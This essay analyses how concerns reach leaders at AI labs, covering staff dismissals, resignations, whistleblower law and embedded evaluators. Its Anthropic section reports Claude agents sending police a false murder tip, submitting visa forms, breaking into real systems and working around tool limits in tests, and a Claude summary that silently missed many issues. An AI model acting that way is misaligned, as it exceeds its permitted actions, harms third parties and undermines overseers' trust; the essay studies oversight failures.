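The three dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for them, because employees have to judge their own risk from what they can see. They saw three colleagues lose their jobs soon after working closely with outside evaluators or on slowing AI development, and heard only a general explanation. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Employees can learn from such episodes to keep quiet, as some of the people interviewed by Milliken and colleagues did.

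The letter warns of a chilling effect, in which fear of being watched or punished reduces legitimate speech. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". People who don't know what is allowed usually avoid anything that might be forbidden, so an employee who wants to ask METR a technical question may decide not to, even though OpenAI would not have objected.

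Evidence of this effect from anyone else is thin. Forlini describes a continuing controversy inside OpenAI but relies largely on the letter. OpenAI responded through an unnamed research leader, who wrote in a memo to staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The research leader also strongly endorsed the letter's recommendations, which included clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would reduce the guesswork for staff whether or not the dismissals were fair.

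David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, also resigned around this time and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) says TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which guarantees periodic failures that grow with the models' abilities.

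People kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. Seven weeks later, more than two dozen sources discussed debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic with Axios. Anonymity protected these sources, some of whom may not have been employees. Employees who email a manager or meet an outside evaluator do so under their own names, so those conversations could have declined even while leaks to the press continued.

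Such a decline would do the most damage where few people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows of a fault independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, that falls to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. If only one person knows, it falls from 50% to 20%. OpenAI could measure part of the effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised under their own names before and after October, and an outside assessor could ask staff in confidence what they had decided not to say.

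### How much the leaders already know

Sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Employees at several frontier labs also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security.

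These executives very likely know about the risks in general. Altman has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written an essay in favour of slowing it. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

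In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up.

According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. That is at most about 9% of its staff, if the company still had at least the 4,500 employees reported in March. The share is a poor measure of opinion because some people who agreed will have preferred not to sign, but hundreds of employees were willing to state a concern publicly alongside colleagues.

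The executives and their critics may mean different things by "in touch." A chief executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still not know that a particular test is running without a monitor. They won't learn that by reading more essays about superintelligence. The two employees' emails contained this kind of specific information, and some executives had it for months. Employees who call executives out of touch may also be describing a disagreement. An executive who knows about the missing monitor may think the release matters more, which will look much like ignorance to the engineer who reported it.

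### How responsible employees can form an irresponsible company

One explanation for why the labs keep going when so many of their staff are worried is that a company can take a risk that nearly all its employees would reject. Suppose a release needs 100 engineers, and each privately thinks it should wait a month. An engineer who refuses alone may lose the job and delays the release by a few days at most, because the company gives the work to someone else. If sixty refused together, the release would stop. But none of them knows that the other fifty-nine would join in, so all 100 keep working.

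Hiring and resignations add to this, because the people most troubled by a lab's direction tend not to apply, or are more likely to resign if they already work there. The remaining staff become more comfortable with the risks without any manager intending it. Dividing work into small parts has a similar effect, because few people can see the whole danger. Financial incentives distort the decision further. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so in purely financial terms a catastrophe costs the company no more than bankruptcy does.

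Many employees also have an argument for staying that is hard to dismiss. If their company slowed down alone, a less careful competitor might take the lead. Marks said companies keep building partly for this reason and partly because of commercial pressure. The argument may be correct at one lab but not at all of them, since each lab's staff would have to be more responsible than the rest. Much of the appeal of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter is that if the labs agreed to slow down together, nobody would need to decide who was right.

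This shows that a lab can be irresponsible even if its staff are decent, not that any particular lab is. The explanation also assumes that nearly everyone is worried, which may not be true in a company that grows as fast as OpenAI. New employees bring habits from previous jobs, and many of them see AI simply as a good job. They could support a quick release without anyone having silenced them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate incidents. But on 28 August, two days after saying that its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra. It is unclear whether this was the same run.

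### Leaving in order to be heard

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026 and announced it on social media. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

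The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people try voice for longer. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have been the most forceful critics. But the threat of exit also gives critics some power, since an organisation can more easily ignore people who will never leave.

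Hirschman noticed that critics who stay can become harmless. He drew on James Thomson's account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the accepted doubter. Ball's objections were so predictable that they carried little information, and his colleagues could hear him out, feel that they had considered the other side and continue as before. Resignation is harder to discount, because people seldom give up a good job just to repeat a routine objection.

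Coxon told Anthropic's leaders little they had not already heard. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, confirmed other parts of the post. Both men said these things while still employed, so an Anthropic researcher did not have to resign to criticise the industry in public. Resigning did bring Coxon a larger audience, and NPR reports that it caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside AI.

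Resigning also deprives everyone who wanted the company to change of an ally inside it. Coxon can no longer question a training plan in a meeting, and his replacement may be less inclined to. Hirschman thought people are especially slow to leave organisations capable of great harm, because they believe things would get even worse if they left. A safety researcher who stays for that reason may be right, but they can't easily test the belief from inside, and the company has little reason to fear losing them.

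Public resignation suits broad warnings better than specific ones. Coxon and Robinson criticised the direction of whole companies, which they could do without revealing trade secrets. An engineer who resigns over one unmonitored test would have to describe the test to be convincing, and the details are probably confidential. If the engineer leaves them out, readers have only a general complaint about safety, which the company can answer by saying it takes safety seriously.

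## Late discovery at Anthropic despite open internal writing

Researchers at Anthropic criticise the company in public under their own names, so fear probably doesn't explain most of what its leaders fail to hear. The leaders also write a lot, and any employee can read much of it. Yet on 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had done things on real websites that nobody at the company had intended. In one case a model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and nobody at the company knew for 72 days.

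### What the leaders write

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends at least a third of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks he takes staff through a document of three or four pages about the company, its models and the wider industry, then answers questions. He also writes often in his own Slack channel, sometimes in response to worries raised in staff surveys. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees by then, and he thought speaking to them directly achieved something hard to achieve through six levels of management.

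Ami Vora, a product executive at Anthropic, has described open Slack "notebooks" in which leaders post their goals and results. An engineer can read what a director several levels up is trying to do in the director's own words, which avoids the losses in Williamson's formula. A team can also learn from a notebook that another team is already building the same thing.

Information moves up to leaders less easily. They learn from the notebooks only if readers reply to theirs or if they also read what junior staff write. Anyone who corrects a director's results there does so in front of the whole company, and Detert and Edmondson described an unspoken rule against embarrassing the boss in public. Amodei's surveys and question sessions give staff another way to reach him, but staff can only raise problems they know about.

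Leaders also have good reason to write less candidly if they expect their internal posts to leak. In March 2026 someone leaked a post in which Amodei attacked OpenAI over its dealings with the Pentagon, and he apologised for its tone.

Both descriptions come from executives, who know what they post but not how much of it their staff read.

### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's actions into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some happened in tests and others while employees were using Claude for their own work. Several of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had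 disclosed over the summer.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, sent the false tip on 18 July during a test the company was running, in which the model invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, included a police tip form, which the model filled in as though it were a witness. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

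The Philadelphia police department's email system marked the tip as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic had a transcript of the test, but nobody had read that either.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test transcripts, which it had been doing since July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the review started with cybersecurity tests and left those Anthropic considered lower-risk until last. It made sense to start with the most dangerous tests, but the low rating seems to have reflected the task, which was harmless on most web pages but not on a police form, which a random choice of pages will sometimes include.

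Police told ABC News (*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026) that they first heard about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip. Nobody at the company knew about the tip for the first 72 days, but the nine-day delay after that is harder to excuse. Anthropic was sure enough to stop the test on the day it found the tip, and the police needed little more than a date and the text to find it in their records. Anthropic also had other agencies to notify, and it may have wanted to understand all the cases before describing any of them. But in a murder investigation, an immediate provisional warning would have been better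 than a complete one nine days later.

While the search through old transcripts was under way, tests were still producing new cases. Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports that Novaknown relays. The department processed none of them. If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic could have barred its models from submitting forms in any test, which might have prevented both the Philadelphia tip and the August applications.

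### Searching 481 million transcripts

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July had also gone unnoticed. Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The knowledge was split between two companies, so Anthropic's internal notebooks could not help. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

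Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had analysed anything, staff assembling transcripts to share with it found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That break-in had gone undiscovered for about seven months, far longer than the Philadelphia tip.

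Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. At one minute each, reading those would take a person 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had found no other cases as severe as the break-ins.

That search may not have covered the right transcripts, and it was poorly suited to finding the tip even if it did. Signs of internet access are suspicious in a test meant to run offline, but the test that produced the tip was meant to use the internet, so every transcript from it would have shown them. The tip was also less severe than a break-in, so a reviewer looking for break-ins could have seen it and moved on.

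### Why open channels did not help

In cases of silence, filtering, split knowledge and disregarded warnings, at least one person knows something. In the Philadelphia case, software recorded what the model did, but nobody read the record.

For a leader to learn of such a case, someone has to read the transcript, recognise that something is wrong, and write about it where others can see. Somebody with authority then has to read what they wrote. Open writing makes the last two steps much easier. But even in a company where everyone posts everything they know, the leaders would have heard nothing about the tip before 28 September.

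The employees who set up the test knew that it chose pages at random and that the instructions allowed forms. One of them could have foreseen the trouble and posted a warning in July, but a leader might not have read it, because open channels get harder to follow as a company grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every employee posts one 200-word message a day and spends 40 minutes a day reading. At 250 words a minute, each employee can read 50 messages a day.

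| Employees | Time to read every message | Share each person can read | Average number of people who read both of two given messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 minutes | 100% | 50 |
| 500 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 10% | 5 |
| 2,500 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 2% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 66 hours 40 minutes | 1% | 0.5 |

The average message has 50 readers in every row, because the number of readers grows as fast as the number of messages. People who post will therefore feel they still have an audience. But the chance that a particular executive reads a given message falls from 100% to 2% by the time the company reaches 2,500 people.

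The last column matters for split knowledge. If people choose messages at random, the chance that any one of *n* employees reads both of two messages is (50/*n*)², so on average 2,500/*n* people read both. Suppose one message says that a test picks random websites, and another says that the test's instructions allow the model to submit forms. Everyone in a company of 50 would read both, but in a company of 2,500 only one person would on average, and that person may be busy with other work.

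Employees follow their own team's channels rather than reading at random, so two related messages within a team will have more shared readers than the table suggests, and two from different teams will have fewer. Employees also tend to read what their leaders write. If 25 leaders post every day and all 2,500 employees read them, those posts take up half of everyone's reading time, and an ordinary message drops from 50 readers to about 25. The notebooks leaders use to share goals can therefore crowd out messages that might warn them of a problem.

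### Letting Claude do the reading

Anthropic's staff now give some of this reading to Claude, which they can use in Slack. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes how Steph Soderborg, who works on product strategy and operations, wanted to know every problem that business customers had reported in the past week. Claude searched the channels for incidents, escalations, support and product feedback. About 50 minutes later it posted a list of 23 open and 14 resolved issues, with links to the original threads. This brought reports from many teams closer to the people who decide what to fix. Soderborg thought the job would have taken her at least a week, if she had done it at all.

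When Soderborg asked Claude to check its work, it found 15 more issues. The original list therefore contained 37 of at least 52 issues, or at most about 71%. It had probably looked complete, since a reader couldn't tell from a tidy list of 37 problems that another 15 were missing.

Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing, asked Claude to turn a Slack thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers, and had a draft in about two minutes. When she asked whether everything in it was correct, Claude separated the claims it had verified from those that were its own framing. Thanki noticed only afterwards that Claude had worked from a truncated version of the thread, which had skewed the draft. She pasted in the fuller context, and the document was ready for review after four versions and 45 minutes.

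Fact-checking had not exposed the missing messages, because a document can get every fact right and still emphasise the wrong things. Thanki was well placed to notice because she was handling the request herself. An executive who asks an AI system about threads they have never read would be much less likely to notice. The effect is similar to information filtering, even though nobody chose to leave anything out.

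Todorova's post promotes a product that Anthropic sells, so it probably features tasks that went well. That makes the two lapses more believable, but the post is little evidence of how common they are. Claude can search only the channels and documents that staff have opened to it, and a Slack search cannot find what nobody has posted. If a leader had asked Claude before 28 September for every known problem with Anthropic's tests, the list would presumably have omitted the Philadelphia tip.

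### What Anthropic changed

After the July disclosures, Anthropic concentrated on models escaping from tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which removes the long wait for someone to read the transcript. But submitting a form on a page the model has permission to visit is not an escape, so the software might well not have flagged the tip.

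In October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in the October report in trials, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it is also changing its training because it attributes most of the cases to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

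Cutting web access is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if nobody is paying attention. But it makes the tests less realistic, since customers use Claude on the live internet. It also applies only to evaluations, and some of the October cases arose when employees were using Claude for ordinary work. For those cases, Anthropic still relies on containment, better training and someone noticing the problem.

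### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Anthropic found these cases itself and published them. The police did not know the tip existed, and Anthropic could have stopped the test and kept quiet. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to an account of The Verge's reporting on Bot Mutiny. A company that searches hundreds of millions of old transcripts will also look worse than one that never searches, because it will have more problems to disclose. Anthropic went 72 days without noticing the tip, longer than the 55 days between the first sighting and the discovery at OpenAI, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving during that time, while nobody at Anthropic had seen the tip.

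The harm was small largely by luck. Philadelphia's spam filter and its requirement that a person review tips kept the false tip from reaching detectives, and Novaknown points out that nothing on Anthropic's side caught it. When a company reports its own problems, outsiders also cannot tell how much it has missed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has since given METR staff employee-like access, which could provide some of that verification.

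The White House now requires companies to disclose such cases, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), so disclosing them may soon be weaker evidence of candour. Anthropic could show whether it is getting better at noticing these cases by publishing, for each one, the date the model acted, the date an employee found out and the date the company told those affected.

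## Reporting channels that bypass managers

A reporting channel that bypasses managers makes a warning more likely to reach leaders, but only if staff dare to use it. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about testing wrote to them directly, and the executives knew who was complaining. A formal channel can often keep the reporter's name secret.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

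In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, and estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove he knew. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

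Much of what outsiders know about these labs comes from former employees, such as French-Owen and Blankevoort. An agreement that stops departing staff from talking about their lab therefore blocks a reporting channel that managers can't otherwise control.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to support open criticism, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. They argued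 that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes and other violations, and that many of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law.

### What SB 53 requires

California addressed part of this problem with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects the law to the concerns of OpenAI and DeepMind staff. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

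AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. No frontier developer may retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected report, but only large ones must provide an internal process for anonymous reports.

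Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court could limit that to part of a safety team or extend it to anyone who works on information security, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The law leaves out contractors, though labs often hire them to test models.

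A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

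Employees can also report violations of the law's transparency rules. These require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. LawAI points out that an older California law protects all employees, covered or not, who report such violations to the authorities.

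| Concern | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Six teams have written the same software library | No |
| A research result is wrong | Only if it makes a public statement about catastrophic risk false and misleading, for example |
| A model could seriously injure 40 people | Not as a catastrophic risk |
| A model could help a criminal carry out a huge cyberattack | Probably not as a catastrophic risk, because a person would be directing it |
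| A large developer skipped a safeguard that its published framework promises | Yes |
| The company failed to report a critical safety incident in time | Yes |

SB 53 does not cover most of the inefficiency at OpenAI and Meta. A Meta engineer who thought data labelling had left a core team understaffed could not have used the law to complain about waste, and the Instagram breach probably fell below its threshold too. A legislature has good reason not to regulate duplicate code, but companies that build a reporting channel only to comply with SB 53 will learn little from it about the problems that slow them down.

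### One report, step by step

Lena, an invented engineer, tests models for a large frontier developer. On 26 May she discovers that the company has switched off a monitor during some training runs, although the company promised in its published framework to use it. Her manager wants to deal with this after the next release.

She could report a catastrophic risk, but she would have to explain how a missing monitor might lead to more than 50 casualties. It is much easier to report that the company has broken its own framework, since she can quote the promise and attach the log. How useful SB 53 is to staff therefore depends on how specific their company's framework is. If her company had promised monitoring only "where appropriate", she would have a weaker case.

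Lena files her report anonymously that day. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must also share her report and its response with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. If the last quarterly briefing was on 25 May, the next could be as late as 25 August.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after staff saw the first signs of trouble. A company on the same timetable could meet every deadline in SB 53 and still not tell its directors until six weeks after the break-in. A sensible company would pass on an urgent report the same day, but the law doesn't require it to.

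Lena can go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority at any point, without waiting for the company. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator instead.

If the company fires her in October, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that accused her of mishandling documents, as OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed, would have to meet that standard. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

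Her anonymity could make this case harder to win, because she has to show that the company knew or guessed who filed the report, and the company can deny it.

LawAI also points out that Lena needs only good faith to use the internal process, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported to be protected from retaliation. If she honestly reports a hunch and someone works out who she is, she may have no claim under SB 53. Detert and Edmondson found that employees already tend to think they need solid data before speaking up, and under this rule they are partly right.

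The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Lena's lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent because the company could have to pay damages and legal fees.

### Enforcement and the federal proposal

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and no lawsuit or penalty under its whistleblower provisions appears to be public. Staff could have used them without any public record, because the law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and the Attorney General's first annual summary, with anonymous totals, is due from January 2027. The summary will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so reports made inside a company may not appear in it.

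It is also unclear what the state would do with a serious report. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with making companies post notices of employees' rights, which should at least reduce uncertainty about what is allowed.

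In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Congress does not appear to have passed it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a narrower federal act could leave Californian staff with less protection than they have now.

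### The companies' own policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. One criterion, speak-up culture, covered whether a framework commits the company to letting staff report problems safely. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

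| Company | Speak-up culture | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 49% |
| G42 | 90% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | 75% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or lower, it seems | 12% |

DeepMind's figure is uncertain because the study is inconsistent. It reports that the eight companies outside the top four scored 10% or lower, but it gives OpenAI, one of those eight, 25%.

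Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of its safety framework to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Reports about that officer would go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect staff who made reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

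Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company wrote in its framework. The scores leave out OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. They also leave out Google's company-wide helpline, which DeepMind's staff can use. The study assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework.

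The promises are still useful because employees can hold a company to them. In California, employees can report a company for breaking its published framework, so Anthropic's detailed promises gave its staff more grounds for a report than DeepMind's did. But Anthropic's anonymous route was for breaches of the framework, so someone who thought the framework was too weak would have had to say so openly.

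### Outsiders inside the labs

Whistleblowing depends on an employee deciding to speak, but labs have recently begun to let outsiders look for problems too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff what its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), calls employee-like access. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

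The arrangement had its first public test three weeks later. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing details that could speed up other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, although readers could not check much of the evidence.

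Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole text. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access learn more but may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

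OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project.

| Assessor | Access | What the company can hold back | What the assessor can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Non-public information | Say that Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |
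| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | List the access OpenAI refused, and give the board's safety committee an unredacted report |

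METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols, including waiting periods before publication.

Transluce's unredacted report is the clearest of these bypass channels because it gives board members findings that no OpenAI executive has edited. If OpenAI refuses it access, Transluce can appeal to the same committee. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework allows the board to reverse management's decisions, so the report will reach people who can act on it.

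Telling an outside assessor about a problem is a less certain route. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against gossip, but it gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo publishes the kind of information that managers tend to filter out. SB 53 also doesn't list outside assessors among the people to whom staff can safely report.

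Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders need such access because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development.

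Some critics doubt that deeper access would be enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could end the arrangement at will, and that METR's people are socially too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR contradicted Anthropic in its November review, which makes the charge of dependence less convincing. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

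Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that other researchers can't improve methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI without seeing the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. These methods aren't settled, so the verdict rests largely on judgement. Anthropic's redactions in November are a good example of the problem.

### Evidence from hotlines and aviation

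The best evidence on internal hotlines comes from a 2020 paper by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained a large hotline provider's records, which covered more than a million reports at roughly a thousand listed US companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

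These results suggest that a busy hotline is a sign of a healthy company. Staff may report more where they trust managers to respond, and managers may then fix problems before anyone sues. The paper can't show that the hotline itself caused the better outcomes, because well-run companies may both attract reports and avoid lawsuits. Most hotline complaints concern colleagues, harassment or fraud, which investigators know how to check, but checking a complaint that a safety test is misleading may require an expert from the same team.

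Aviation gives reporters more protection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

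The scheme is popular with pilots, but it is hard to say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Researchers also can't use the reports to measure how common a mistake is, since people choose what to report.

AI companies have no close equivalent to the aviation scheme. A researcher who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet has to tell an employer who may punish the mistake. SB 53 protects people from retaliation for making a report, but unlike the aviation scheme, it doesn't excuse the error they report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report risks and near misses to governments and independent experts, and share them with other developers that do the same. A warning could then pass from one lab to another, unlike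 United's, which never reached TWA. But the companies would do the reporting, so an engineer's account of a near miss would still have to get past the engineer's managers.

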